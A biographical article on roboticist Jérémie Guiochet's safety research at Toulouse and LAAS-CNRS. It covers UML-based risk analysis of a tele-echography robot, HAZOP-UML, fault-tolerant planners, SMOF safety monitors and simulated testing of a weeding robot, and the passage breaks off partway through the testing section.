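# Jérémie Guiochet: career and research on the safety of robots and machine learning systems

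## Training in Toulouse and the safety of a medical robot, to 2004

Jérémie Guiochet is a professor of computer science at the University of Toulouse and does his research at LAAS-CNRS, a French national laboratory there. He studies how engineers can find the dangers in robots and other autonomous systems, control those dangers, and justify claiming that a system is safe enough to use. His earliest publications, from 2002 to 2004, are about a robot that held an ultrasound probe against a patient's body.

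Dependability, the broadest term in his field, is the ability of a system to deliver a service that its users can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) lists safety as one of the five attributes of dependability, along with availability, reliability, integrity and maintainability, and defines it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Guiochet instead used the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. This definition makes safety a matter of degree. A robot that touches people always carries some risk, so someone has to estimate that risk and decide how much to accept.

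Risk, in this sense, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In *Safety Analysis of a Medical Robot for Tele-echography* (2002), Guiochet and Vilchis give the example of a sharp edge, a hazard that may or may not hurt someone depending on the situation. Risk analysis, the first stage of risk management, means identifying a system's hazards and estimating how likely and how severe the resulting harm is. Engineers then judge whether the risk is tolerable and, if it is not, choose protective measures to reduce it.

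Guiochet studied at two French engineering schools, taking a degree in electronics and computer science at ENSEIRB in Bordeaux and completing a doctorate at INSA Toulouse in 2003. His profile on HAL, the French open archive, lists his thesis as *Maîtrise de la sécurité des systèmes de la robotique de service* ("Safety management of service robot systems"). The subtitle translates as "a UML approach based on system risk analysis". Two of his regular co-authors in these years, Gilles Motet and Claude Baron, worked at LESIA, an INSA laboratory. Guiochet gave LESIA as his address in 2002, and a 2004 paper lists him under both LESIA and Université de Toulouse II.

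The "service robots" of the thesis title work outside the factory. Guiochet, Motet, Baron and the roboticist Bertrand Tondu explained in *Safety and robotics*, part of their 2007 overview for Techniques de l'Ingénieur, why such robots needed a new kind of safety study. Accidents with industrial robots came mainly from failures of the fences and barriers around them, and people went inside these only to program or repair the robots. A service robot works beside people, so a fence would defeat its purpose.

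### The TER robot

TER, short for robotic tele-echography, was an extreme case because the robot had to touch the patient. Ultrasound scanning requires a trained operator, and a small-town clinic or an emergency vehicle may not have one. A French consortium of universities, hospitals and companies therefore built a system in which an expert physician moves a dummy probe and a robot elsewhere repeats the movement with a real one.

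In the arrangement Guiochet and Vilchis described, the physician's dummy probe sits on a force-feedback device that pushes back with up to 6.4 newtons, so the physician feels the contact with the distant patient's body. Two telephone data lines of 128 kilobits per second join the sites. One carries the video call and the ultrasound images, and the other carries the robot's control data. An operator, who need not be an ultrasound specialist, stands next to the patient. The operator prepares the patient, sets up the robot, watches the procedure and can interrupt it.

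The robot moves its probe with cables and pneumatic artificial muscles, which shorten as air pressure rises and lengthen as it falls. The team chose this design partly for safety. After studying how doctors press and slide the probe during an ordinary scan, they chose a parallel structure, in which several actuators hold the probe between them, because it has a smaller reach than a conventional robot arm and fewer ways to collide with someone. A patient's body is hard to model exactly, but the muscles give a little under load and so tolerate errors in the model. Pressing the emergency stop cuts both air and electricity, so the muscles lengthen and the pressure on the patient drops to zero.

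The project went as far as examining people. *Experiments with the TER Tele-echography Robot* (Guerraz, Hennion and colleagues, 2002) reported first experiments aimed at examining pregnant women, and Adriana Vilchis's doctoral thesis, *Robotic tele-echography*, covers trials between Grenoble and Toulouse, Brest and Toulon.

### Why Guiochet chose UML

Engineers already had techniques for each part of the safety problem. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA), the analyst asks how each component could fail and traces the consequences. Human factors specialists had task analysis, which breaks down what people must do and what they need to know to do it, and separate methods for studying human error.

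Each of these had its own experts and notation. In *Toward a Human-Centered UML for Risk Analysis* (2004), Guiochet, Motet and colleagues argued that this division of labour itself caused trouble, because specialists who describe the same system in different languages contradict and misunderstand one another. For TER, the experts included doctors, who had to be able to check that the engineers had understood an ultrasound examination.

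They responded by putting all the analyses on one set of drawings in UML, the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams for describing systems and their use. The paper concedes that UML lacks formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each diagram means, so nobody can prove from the drawings alone that a design has a given property. Formal languages allow such proofs, but industrial engineers seldom used them and found them hard to learn. Guiochet and his co-authors therefore chose a notation that everyone in the project could read. They based their error analysis on the UML "message" rather than the "action", because the definition of "action" had changed repeatedly between versions 1.4 and 2.0 of the language.

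### From the examination to the messages

The analysts first draw the ordinary ultrasound examination, without a robot, as a set of use cases, each of which stands for one thing that people do in it. TER had four: performing the scan, managing the probe, managing the patient and making the diagnosis. The robot's designer has to consider all four, because the specialist does them more or less at once, changing the probe's settings and talking to the patient while scanning. A robot that supported only the scan would make no provision for the other three. This step led to TER's two-way video link, because managing the patient includes conversations between patient and specialist.

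Next the analysts add the machine and redraw the diagram with new actors. An actor is any person or outside system that interacts with the system under study. In the TER model, the distant expert's site replaces the specialist, and the robot and an operator join the patient as actors. The analysts then decide which use cases fall inside the computer control system. They move diagnosis to the expert's site, leave out probe management because it never involves the control system, and keep robot management.

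The third step is to draw a sequence diagram for each remaining use case. Each participant has a vertical line, and arrows between the lines show the messages they send each other, in chronological order. A message can be a command from one piece of software to another or something a person does to the machine, such as opening a valve. The rest of the method depends on treating the two alike. In UML, these diagrams are meant to describe what may happen, but Guiochet and colleagues used them as instructions that fix a safe order of work.

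Several steps in the installation of TER were ordered for safety. The operator connects to the expert's site first, because the connection can take a long time and a patient should not lie waiting with a robot on the body. Calibration for the patient's build comes before calibration of the robot, because the robot's settings depend on it. The robot's muscles are filled with air only after installation and calibration, since the robot cannot move without air pressure and people can work around it safely.

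### Eleven ways for a message to go wrong

In 2002 Guiochet and Vilchis had looked for human errors in these diagrams with a short list taken from the study of human error: omitted actions, badly performed actions and unplanned ones. They found, for example, that the operator might forget to connect to the expert's site, or that the patient might try to catch hold of the robot. The later work, which Guiochet and Baron set out in a 2003 conference paper, *UML Based FMECA in Risk Analysis*, took its list from the notation itself. A UML message has a fixed set of parts: the interaction it belongs to, the messages before and after it, a sender and a receiver, the times of sending and receiving, its arguments (the data it carries), a response, and a period in which the receiver deals with it. Each part can be wrong, and going through them gives eleven generic error models:

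- E.1: the message does not belong to the planned interaction.
- E.2: one or more messages come in the wrong order.
- E.3: a message is missing.
- E.4: the object that should receive the message does not exist.
- E.5: the sending or receiving happens too early or too late.
- E.6: the arguments are of the wrong type.
- E.7: the number of arguments is wrong.
- E.8: the arguments have the wrong value.
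- E.9: the response returns values other than those expected.
- E.10: the receiver deals with the message outside the time allowed.
- E.11: no link joins sender and receiver.

Most of these errors apply to people as well as software. A user who types a letter where the program requires a number commits E.6, and one who opens a pressure valve too far commits E.8. According to Guiochet and colleagues, the first three are the common human errors. E.4 is rare because it occurs only when the interface itself is absent, and E.9 is mainly useful for software and electronics.

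An analyst who knows little psychology can apply such a list to each message without relying on imagination to think of accidents. This was very useful in medical robotics around 2002, when Guiochet and Vilchis searched for guidelines on human error with such robots and found none. Guiochet also used the parts of a diagram to identify possible deviations in his later method, HAZOP-UML.

### One message in the failure table

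The errors then go into an FMECA table. Each row covers one way a message can fail and lists the effects, severity and probability of the failure, how to detect it during use, and possible remedies. Severity runs from 5 (negligible) through minor, major and severe to 1 (catastrophic). The five probability levels are frequent, probable, occasional, rare and impossible.

The published example is the message "Set air pressure in artificial muscles". Guiochet and colleagues worked through three of its possible failures.

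| Failure | Severity | Probability | Detection | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted (E.3) | 4, minor | Probable | Pressure sensor | Detailed manual, training, on-screen steps; a pumping test before teleoperation starts |
| Wrong order (E.2): air before electrical power | 2, severe | Probable | None listed | Detailed manual, training, on-screen steps; an interlock, still to be defined |
| Pressure too high (E.8) | 1, catastrophic | Occasional | Operator reads a pressure gauge | Markings on the gauge; pressure regulators ahead of the muscles |

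If the operator forgets to supply the air, the muscles have no power and the robot doesn't move. The only harm is that the patient has to wait and may become anxious.

Filling the muscles before switching on the electrical power is much worse. The control system has not yet initialised its outputs, so one of them may spike when the power comes on and cause the robot to move without a command. The table lists the operator as the likely victim, because the patient is not yet in place. Two actions that are harmless in one order can therefore injure someone in the other, and inspecting each part separately would probably not reveal this danger, since every part works as designed.

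Too much pressure can push the converters that regulate the air supply to their limit and partly or completely destroy them. The robot may then move uncontrollably while resting on the patient's body. This failure is estimated to be less likely than the wrong order, but both are rated high risk.

A better manual and more training make a mistake less likely, but they still depend on the operator remembering what to do. An interlock that blocks the air supply until the power is on, or a regulator that caps the pressure, is a stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on the operator's memory. The table lists both kinds of remedy as candidates for the designers to choose from. Filling it in also revealed that nobody had yet determined the maximum pressure the converters could withstand.

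The tables for hardware and software have nearly the same form. The 2002 analysis, which used a coarser severity scale of three levels, lists a pierced muscle as frequent but harmless, because the muscle loses air and presses less on the patient. In case the control processor freezes, the robot needs a watchdog, a separate device that reacts when a regular signal stops. For a processor that produces random output, Guiochet and Vilchis proposed two control channels that calculate the same command and compare results.

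One row of that analysis shows how an operator's mistake can affect the robot's movement. To calibrate TER, the operator moves a position sensor over the patient's body, and the control system builds a model of the body from a limited number of points. Mishandling the sensor produces a bad model. A second diagram shows that the control software uses this model to calculate the lengths that set the robot's position, so the probe may press too hard. The proposed remedy is to display the model and have the operator approve it or recalibrate, which helps only if the operator can recognise a bad model.

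### What the method leaves to judgement

Guiochet and Vilchis traced that chain by reading one diagram after another. UML had no tool or rule for following an error from object to object, and they acknowledged that they relied on interpretation. An analyst who overlooked the second diagram would record the calibration error as a nuisance. The number of diagrams also grows quickly, and someone who knows UML well has to pick out those that matter for safety.

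The probabilities are also matters of opinion. Guiochet and colleagues considered it impossible to put a number on the chance of a human error, and Guiochet and Vilchis thought the same of software failures, so the probabilities are expressed as verbal levels. These levels describe the probability that the failure occurs, because that is easier to estimate than the probability of harm. The two can differ greatly when a failure only occasionally injures someone. People must still decide whether the resulting risk is acceptable, as the definition of safety requires.

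The form of the table leaves two further gaps. FMECA considers one failure at a time, so it does not show what happens when two coincide. Fault trees do show this, but in 2002 Guiochet and Vilchis were still working out how to derive them from UML. The eleven models also classify human errors but not their causes. Filling the muscles too early gets the same code, E.2, whether the operator was tired or misled by a confusing panel, though the two causes need different remedies.

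Guiochet and colleagues called their application of the method to the first TER prototype successful. Their evidence was a worked case in which they carried the method through on a real robot and found an unsafe order of operations and a missing pressure limit while the design could still be changed. They reported no comparison with a team using the older, separate techniques, so the case cannot show whether a shared notation helps find more hazards or reduces misunderstandings. They planned studies in other fields to complete and validate the work, software to connect the failure tables to the diagrams, and a fuller account of how human errors arise.

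## Toulouse III, LAAS-CNRS and the habilitation, 2005–2015

By April 2007 Guiochet was a senior lecturer at Université Toulouse III Paul Sabatier and a member of TSF, the dependable computing and fault tolerance team at LAAS-CNRS. *Security systems in medical robotics* (Guiochet, Motet and colleagues, 2007) lists both affiliations. According to his LAAS-CNRS page, he teaches computer science, industrial computing, dependability and risk management.

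In this field a fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken circuit, a programmer's mistake or an attacker's intrusion. TSF studied all of these. The team's page, LAAS-CNRS's *Dependable Computing and Fault Tolerance*, describes the design of systems that prevent or tolerate faults, including architectures that resist attack and monitors for robots that share space with people. It also describes analysis, such as testing robots in simulation and searching for security vulnerabilities.

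Guiochet began publishing with LAAS colleagues in 2005, the year his HAL profile gives for *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems: How and How Much?* His earlier analysis of the TER ultrasound robot had looked for errors on paper so that the designers could remove them. The new work assumed that some errors would remain in the finished robot and tried to keep it working despite them.

### A robot with two planning models

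A planetary rover has to decide for itself what to do next. It does this with a planner, a program made up of a domain model and a planning engine. The domain model describes the objects the robot deals with, the actions it can take and the constraints on those actions. The planning engine searches for a set of actions that reaches the goals within those constraints. A mistake in the domain model can spoil any plan that depends on it, and testing won't catch every mistake, because nobody can try the robot in every situation it may meet.

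Benjamin Lussier, Félix Ingrand, David Powell, Guiochet and colleagues therefore gave a robot two differently written domain models, so that an error in one would not necessarily end the mission. They published the work in two 2007 conference papers, *Fault Tolerant Planning for Critical Robots* and *Planning with Diversified Models for Fault-Tolerant Robots*. A later survey, *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011), describes the design and the experiment.

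Airliners already used a related idea. In the Airbus A320, each flight control computer runs two differently written programs and cuts off its own output if their results diverge. Planners rule out this kind of comparison, because the same goals usually allow many valid plans that look nothing alike. The LAAS design has four other ways of noticing an error:

- A timer catches a search that has become too slow or has locked up.
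- A plan analyser checks a finished plan against required properties before the robot acts on it.
- A failure detector notices when an action in the plan does not succeed.
- A goal checker confirms, as the plan runs, which goals the robot has actually reached.

A small program called FTplan coordinates the planners, and the scheme depends on its being simple enough to trust. It runs one planner and, if any of the checks finds an error, switches to the other with the remaining goals. FTplan can use a failed planner again later. The planner's plan may have been correct and failed only because of an unexpected obstacle, and even a faulty model can work well in situations that don't involve its fault. If every planner fails in a row from the same starting state, FTplan reports to the operator that the mission has failed, so that the system can go into a safe state.

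The team tested the idea on simulated rovers that had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter during fixed time windows and return to base. One rover had only a mature model that had already run on a real robot. The other had that model and a new, deliberately different one, which represented positions as named places instead of Cartesian coordinates. The researchers used a tool that makes small changes to code to introduce 28 faults into the mature model on both rovers.

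The team tested four missions in each of four increasingly difficult worlds. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times per fault scenario, because small differences in timing could change the outcome even without a fault. The 48 runs took about 20 minutes each, or some 16 hours per scenario. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed more repetitions to draw statistical conclusions about individual combinations.

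With faults present, the rover with two models missed fewer goals of every kind. Under the strictest measure, a mission fails if the rover misses a single photograph. On this measure, the second model improved results by 41% in the three easier worlds, and by 29% when the researchers included the fourth, where long thin obstacles often made even a planner without faults fail.

The rover with two models, one containing an injected fault, still did worse than a rover with one sound model. The prototype had no plan analyser, which the researchers considered a research topic in its own right, so it detected a bad plan only when the plan failed, by which time some goals could be out of reach. The researchers also injected faults into only one model, which is the most favourable case for a backup. Two models of the same rover may reflect the same misunderstanding, and Powell and colleagues name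 related faults between variants as a main cause of failure in designs of this type. The 41% therefore measures how well a sound second model can compensate for a faulty first one, but gives little indication of how often both would be wrong together.

### Guide words and diagrams

In these years Guiochet also returned to finding hazards before anyone builds the robot. The main result of this work was HAZOP-UML, a method that applies guide words such as "no" or "late" to the elements of UML diagrams. LAAS-CNRS's *Publications* lists six papers on it from 2010 to 2013. Powell co-wrote all six and Mohamed Kaâniche, another LAAS researcher, co-wrote three. The fullest account is Guiochet's *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016).

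HAZOP, short for hazard operability, comes from the process industries of the 1970s. A team takes a parameter of a chemical plant, such as temperature or flow, and combines it with a guide word. "Temperature" and "more" suggest overheating, while "flow" and "reverse" suggest backflow in a pipe. The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what would protect against it. Unlike FMECA, the failure analysis Guiochet had used on TER, HAZOP starts with deviations from the intended behaviour and can begin before the components exist.

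The weak point of standard HAZOP is the choice of parameters. They are obvious for a chemical plant but not for a robot helping someone out of a chair, and the method has no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. Guiochet took the parameters from UML, as he had taken the TER error models from the parts of a message. The analyst goes through the parts of each diagram in order and applies the guide words that make sense for each part.

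He chose three types of diagram, all of which describe behaviour over time. The first is the use case, which he had already used on TER. Its parameters are the conditions that must hold before the task (preconditions), after it (postconditions) and throughout it (invariants). Six guide words apply to each condition:

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The robot never checks the condition, which may be true or false |
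| Other than | The robot takes a false condition for true, or a true one for false |
| As well as | The check is correct, but something else unexpected is also true |
| Part of | The robot checks only some of the condition |
| Early | The check comes too soon to match what is happening around the robot |
| Late | The check comes too late to match it |

The second is the sequence diagram, whose messages may be physical contacts, gestures, spoken words or commands through a control panel. The analyst considers five aspects of each message: its place in the order, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition attached to it, and the data it carries. "Reverse" applied to the order means that two messages are swapped, and "more" applied to the data means that a value is too high. This largely overlaps with the eleven error models of 2003, but people who don't know UML can still recognise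 the words.

The state machine shows the robot's modes and the transitions between them. Each transition has a triggering event, often a condition that must also hold, a resulting action and a final state. Any of these can deviate. For instance, the event may occur without the robot changing mode, or the robot may change mode when no event has occurred.

Guiochet added drawing rules to limit the number of deviations. The analyst treats the robot as a single unit and draws a separate sequence diagram for each alternative course of events. He advised against using UML's symbols for loops and branches.

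### Standing up with MIRAS

The worked example comes from MIRAS, a motorised walking frame for elderly people who have such difficulty with walking and orientation that an ordinary wheeled frame is not enough. It has a mobile base and a moving handlebar. It helps its user to stand up, walk and sit down, and monitors heartbeat and fatigue.

The "standing up" task has nine conditions. Beforehand, the patient must be sitting, with the robot in front of them and waiting to begin, and the battery must hold enough charge to raise the patient and later help them sit down. Afterwards, the patient must be standing and the robot must be in "admittance mode", in which it yields to the forces the patient applies. Throughout, the patient must hold both handles, the robot must stay in its standing-up mode and the patient's physiological readings must remain acceptable. Applying six guide words to each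 condition gives 54 possible deviations.

Applying "no" to the robot's position produces a scenario in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place. Standing may then take too much effort and the patient may fall, which the analysts considered catastrophic for these patients.

Applying "no" to the battery condition gives a deviation in which the charge is too low but the robot begins to lift anyway. The table lists the effect on the task (the robot stops partway) separately from the effect in the real world (the patient loses balance or falls). Possible causes are a hardware or software failure or an error in the specification. The proposed safeguard is to work out the worst-case power consumption in advance and to rely on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. According to a remark, the patient would most probably drop back onto the seat, but the analyst rates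 severity by the worst case.

"Other than" covers the opposite mistake, in which the battery has enough charge but the robot calculates that it doesn't, and so doesn't start. The patient is confused but nobody is hurt, so the analyst recommends nothing.

Every line in the table is numbered. For this task, the low-battery deviation is line 15, which refers to hazard 6 (a fall due to imbalance caused by the robot) and recommendation 2 (on power consumption). If the designers change the task, the analyst can use these references to find which hazards and safeguards are affected. The analyst also lists assumptions for doctors and robot engineers to confirm.

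The TER tables had given verbal levels of likelihood, but the HAZOP-UML table has no column for probability because Guiochet considered the information needed to estimate risk usually too complex or impossible to obtain. HAZOP-UML covers the hazard, its severity and its remedies.

### Three projects

The method developed through three research projects. PHRIENDS (Physical Human-Robot Interaction: Dependability and Safety) and SAPHARI (Safe and Autonomous Physical Human-Aware Robot Interaction) were European, and the French National Research Agency funded MIRAS (Multimodal Interactive Robot of Assistance in Strolling). LAAS-CNRS's *Related Projects* gives their dates and funding. The manufacturers KUKA Robotics, Airbus Group and Robosoft collaborated with LAAS on this work.

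| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2006–2009 | 2009–2013 | 2011–2015 |
| Robot | KUKA arm on a mobile base that can hand objects to factory workers | Walking frame for elderly patients | Mobile arm that carries boxes of parts among factory workers |
| Use-case deviations considered | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Of these, interpreted | 179 | 134 | 65 |
| Message deviations considered | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
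| Of these, interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Hazards found | 21 | 16 | 28 |

An early report on the first two robots, *A UML-based method for risk analysis of human-robot interactions* (Martin-Guillerez, Guiochet and colleagues, 2010), concluded that neither system was safe as modelled. The team began work on MIRAS, as it had on TER, by considering the task without a robot. *Experience with Model-Based User-Centered Risk Assessment for Service Robots* (Guiochet, Martin-Guillerez and Powell, 2010) describes a hazard analysis of the care setting alone and a second with the robot in it.

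In each project, one analyst trained at LAAS drew the diagrams with the experts and then worked through the deviations alone. A colleague revised the tables, and the experts checked the resulting lists. The analyst could work alone because the diagrams already contained the experts' knowledge, whereas ordinary HAZOP needs a group of specialists for the whole study. Guiochet reported that each study took less than half a month of one person's work, even though the team used spreadsheets and checked by hand. The team also built a prototype tool that generates blank tables from the diagrams.

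A deviation is "interpreted" if the analyst found a meaning for it in the situation. The share of message deviations that were interpreted was 42% in PHRIENDS, 24% in MIRAS and 4% in SAPHARI, although Guiochet judged the three projects nearly equal in complexity. The analysts were different people, and the later ones may have discarded redundant lines sooner, since SAPHARI produced the longest list of hazards from the smallest share. The results still depend heavily on the analyst, even though the guide words determine which questions the analyst asks.

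MIRAS provided the best test of whether HAZOP-UML finds more hazards than simpler methods. A safety analyst and robotics experts had also done a preliminary hazard analysis in a workshop, a common early technique in which a group lists the dangers it can foresee. They found six hazards. HAZOP-UML found the same six and ten others, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. That hazard came up only once, in the analysis of the use cases.

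The use cases and the sequence diagrams each revealed hazards that the other did not. The team tried the state machine only on MIRAS, where it revealed no additional hazards. Guiochet still thought it worthwhile because it revealed further sources of deviation and led to different safety recommendations. Of its 215 deviations, 161 led to a recommendation.

People developing the method made this comparison, on one robot. It shows that HAZOP-UML found more hazards than the workshop did, but not how many both missed, because nobody knows how many hazards the walking frame had.

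### What HAZOP-UML leaves out

Guiochet wrote that HAZOP-UML "does not identify all hazards", which no single technique can do. It is deliberately limited to hazards that arise from the robot's tasks and its interactions with people, and it excludes electrocution and explosion because existing machine standards already cover them. He nevertheless considered the guide words sufficient to find all the major hazards. He based this on experience from the three projects and accepted that it could not be formally proved.

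The diagrams and tables also leave out the surroundings, such as the lighting. A patient who stands up in a dark room may face different dangers from one who does so in daylight. Guiochet left this as an open problem.

Another difficulty is the word "hazard". A potential source of harm can be a cause or a consequence, so an analyst may find one in any of three columns of the table: the deviation, its effect on the task or its effect in the real world. Guiochet's team usually took the real-world effect, which kept the list short. They made exceptions where the remedies would clearly differ, so the MIRAS list separates falls caused by the robot from other falls. Engineers from other fields learned the method in a few days, but Guiochet thought an experienced safety analyst should word the final list.

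Other researchers had already applied HAZOP to UML. Guiochet added a fuller set of guide words, a closer link to the definition of UML, and attention to human error. The nearest alternative was System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), by the American safety researcher Nancy Leveson. STPA also uses guide words, but it describes a system as controllers, actuators, sensors and the process they control, and treats the user as another controller. Guiochet found this unclear for people working with robots, and objected that STPA does not model scenarios of use. However, STPA concentrates on the chain from cause to consequence, which HAZOP-UML follows only far enough to identify the hazard. He compared the designs of the two methods but did not try them on the same robot.

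Justifying a claim that the robot is safe also takes more than a list of hazards and remedies. Quynh Anh Do Hoang worked on this justification with Guiochet, Powell and Kaâniche. Their *Human-robot interactions* (2012) linked the risk analysis to the construction of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

### The habilitation

In 2015 Guiochet obtained his habilitation in embedded systems from Université Toulouse III Paul Sabatier. His HAL profile lists its title as *Trusting robots: Contributions to dependable autonomous collaborative robotic systems*. The habilitation is a French qualification above the doctorate. It lets its holder supervise doctoral research independently, and a senior lecturer normally needs it to become a professor.

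## Safety monitors, simulated testing and safety arguments, 2008–2024

By the time of his habilitation, Guiochet was working regularly with Hélène Waeselynck, a CNRS research director at LAAS. Their joint papers, listed in LAAS-CNRS's *Hélène Waeselynck*, are mainly about monitors that keep robots out of dangerous states and about testing robots in simulated worlds. They later extended both lines of work to machine learning. They jointly supervised doctoral students, including Lola Masson, who worked on monitors, and Thierry Sotiropoulos, who worked on testing and was also supervised by Félix Ingrand.

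### Finding rules for a safety monitor

A safety monitor is a component that detects danger or error and triggers a protective action. It is separate from the main control software it watches, so it can act even when that software is wrong. The main difficulty is deciding which action it should take and when. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers typically wrote these rules case by case, and existing monitors could do little more than cut the power permanently.

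Guiochet's work on safety monitors goes back to *Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes* (2008), which gave a factory robot different permitted ranges for key physical quantities depending on its task. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* (2012) added safety margins so that a monitor could act before the robot reached a dangerous state. *SMOF* (2018), by Mathilde Machin, Guiochet, Waeselynck and colleagues, described the Safety Monitoring Framework, which combined these margins with an automatic search for the monitor's rules.

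Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, applied SMOF to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights. People did this job late at night, when the glare could strain their eyes. A sensor on a support at the robot's side passes 15–20 cm above the lights at up to 1.4 metres per second. The operator waits at the end of the runway and can't see the robot.

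The first step is a hazard analysis with HAZOP-UML. For the Sterela robot, the analysts considered 1,623 deviations, 226 of which were meaningful in context. They identified ten serious hazards and assigned four to the monitor. Operating rules or the mechanical design had to deal with the other six.

The analysts then turn each hazard the monitor covers into a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold and that the monitor can observe, such as "the speed stays below the maximum". Another hazard was that the robot might block the runway during an emergency landing. Sterela had considered having the robot drive itself away, but that would have required guaranteeing the navigation, the battery and everything else involved. Masson and her colleagues proposed that the operator fetch the robot instead, which is possible only if the operator knows where it is. The invariant therefore became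 that the robot must not move when its communication link is down.

Next, the analysts divide the robot's possible states into three groups. Catastrophic states violate the invariant, warning states can lead to a catastrophic state in one step, and the remaining states are safe. For the speed limit, the warning state is a margin just below the maximum. Engineers calculate its width from the worst case, based on how quickly the robot can brake and the monitor can react.

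The analysts also list candidate interventions, such as braking, with the effect of each and the conditions under which it works. SMOF then searches for a way to assign interventions to warning states. It builds sets of rules piece by piece and abandons any partial set that cannot succeed. It tests them with NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that examines every state a model can reach and determines whether a given property holds.

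The rules must be safe and also permissive, meaning that the monitor still lets the robot do its job. SMOF expresses these requirements in a logic of possible futures:

- Safety, AG(¬*cata*): no possible course of events ever reaches a catastrophic state.
- Universal permissiveness, AG(EF(*s*)): whatever state the robot gets into, it can still reach every non-catastrophic state *s*.
- Simple permissiveness, EF(*s*): the robot can reach every non-catastrophic state *s* from its starting state, but may later lose the ability to return to it.

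A monitor that kept the brakes on forever would satisfy the safety condition for the speed limit, but the robot could never move. Stopping may also be unsafe, because a robot that shuts down while crushing a person against an object keeps the person trapped. Masson cites a 2010 study by Malm and colleagues, which found that most accidents between people and robots involve this kind of crushing.

### A fast platform and an extended arm

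Masson also reworked an example from the SAPHARI project, the Kuka arm on a mobile base. One invariant for this robot was that the arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform moves faster than a set speed. The monitor observes whether the speed is low, in the margin or above the limit, and whether the arm is folded or extended. Of the six resulting states, only high speed with an extended arm is catastrophic.

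If the monitor can only brake, it has to do so every time the speed enters the margin, even when the arm is folded. Braking is certain to keep the speed below the limit only if it starts at that point, and nothing could stop the arm from extending once the robot was moving fast. These rules are safe, but they also prevent the harmless case of the robot moving fast with its arm folded. They satisfy neither form of permissiveness, so SMOF finds no solution.

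Masson then gave the monitor a second intervention, which stops a folded arm from extending. With both interventions available, SMOF finds a single set of rules:

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safe, no action | Safe, no action |
| In the margin | Warning: block the arm | Warning: brake |
| Above the limit | Warning: block the arm | Catastrophic, now unreachable |

The robot can now reach all five harmless states. Blocking the arm in the margin also ensures that the brake works when the monitor applies it. A folded arm can no longer extend there, so the robot can be in the margin with its arm out only if it has just sped up from a low speed, which is when braking is effective.

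### When no permissive rule exists

A new intervention takes a lot of engineering work to build and make reliable. In this case, Masson suggested that the designers could instead have accepted the first set of rules, since a robot carrying objects around a factory might never need to exceed the limit.

The designers made a compromise of this kind for the Sterela robot, which must not enter certain areas of the airfield. The monitor could intervene only by bringing the robot to a full stop. Once stopped near a forbidden area, the robot cannot move away by itself, so universal permissiveness fails. SMOF finds a solution if the user asks only for simple permissiveness, but a person must then move the robot and restart it. Masson warned that the effects of relaxing the requirement are hard to judge in larger models, because simple permissiveness does not show whether the robot loses access to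 one state or to nearly all of them.

The same compromise would not work for collisions, because the robot has to work right beside the runway lights, which are themselves obstacles. A monitor that stopped it near every obstacle would prevent it from measuring anything. The robot's two laser sensors could not distinguish a low light from a person, so the designers added a third at the height of the side support. They also gave the monitor an intervention that prevents the robot from moving further towards the lights. With these additions, SMOF found a strategy that stops the robot for tall obstacles and restricts its steering near low ones.

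That solution came from a simplified model with one obstacle and 16 warning states. A more realistic model with several obstacles had 94 warning states, too many for SMOF to search through all the possible sets of rules in a reasonable time. A faster version of the search took four minutes and found no solution. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, following the simpler solution, and NuSMV confirmed that they were safe and universally permissive.

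Designers can also weaken the safety requirement. The Kuka robot was not allowed to tilt an open box of parts too far, but its monitor could not prevent it from picking up a box with the gripper already tilted. The team first allowed tilting in the storage area, where the parts would fall only a short distance. They later found that a lock on the gripper would let them keep the original requirement.

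Finding these solutions took repeated attempts and considerable expertise. Masson therefore extended SMOF to identify which states a set of rules makes unreachable, to let users specify which functions the robot needs, and to suggest new interventions. Once each invariant has its rules, a final check tests for conflicts, such as one rule braking the robot while another accelerates it, and it found none among the Sterela rules.

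These proofs apply to the model, which people build by hand. If they choose the wrong invariant or make a margin too narrow, the rules may be correct in the model and still fail to protect people.

### Testing in simulated worlds

According to Guiochet's HAL profile, *Jérémie Guiochet*, autonomous robots are difficult to test because they may face an infinite number of situations and engineers cannot stage the hazardous ones for real. Field trials are also expensive. Guiochet and his colleagues therefore ran the robots' software in virtual worlds, the subject of the thesis by Sotiropoulos (2018), *Test aléatoire de la navigation de robots dans des mondes virtuels*.

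Simulators simplify physics, so they may hide important faults. In 2017 Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck, Guiochet and Ingrand studied 33 bugs from the development history of the navigation software for Mana, an experimental all-terrain robot at LAAS. Only one, which involved mechanical vibration, needed a highly accurate simulation to reproduce. LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems* concludes that simple simulators can find most of these faults. However, the sample contained only bugs that developers had already found, and others may depend more on physics.

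In a 2020 study, Clément Robert, Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck, Guiochet and Simon Vernhes gave the idea a harder test with Oz, a small weeding robot made by the French company Naïo Technologies. Oz follows rows of vegetables with a laser sensor and uses cameras to find the red stakes where it must turn. Naïo had a simulator but usually ran a single virtual test before taking the robot to a field.

The researchers and Naïo's engineers first described the possible fields and missions with 15 parameters, such as the number of rows, their spacing and the roughness of the ground. A UML diagram showed how the elements fitted together, and a formal grammar ruled out impossible combinations. A field with four rows, for example, must have three spaces between them. The test generator chose random values that obeyed these rules, then randomly filled in details such as the position of each plant, so two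 fields with the same parameters could differ.

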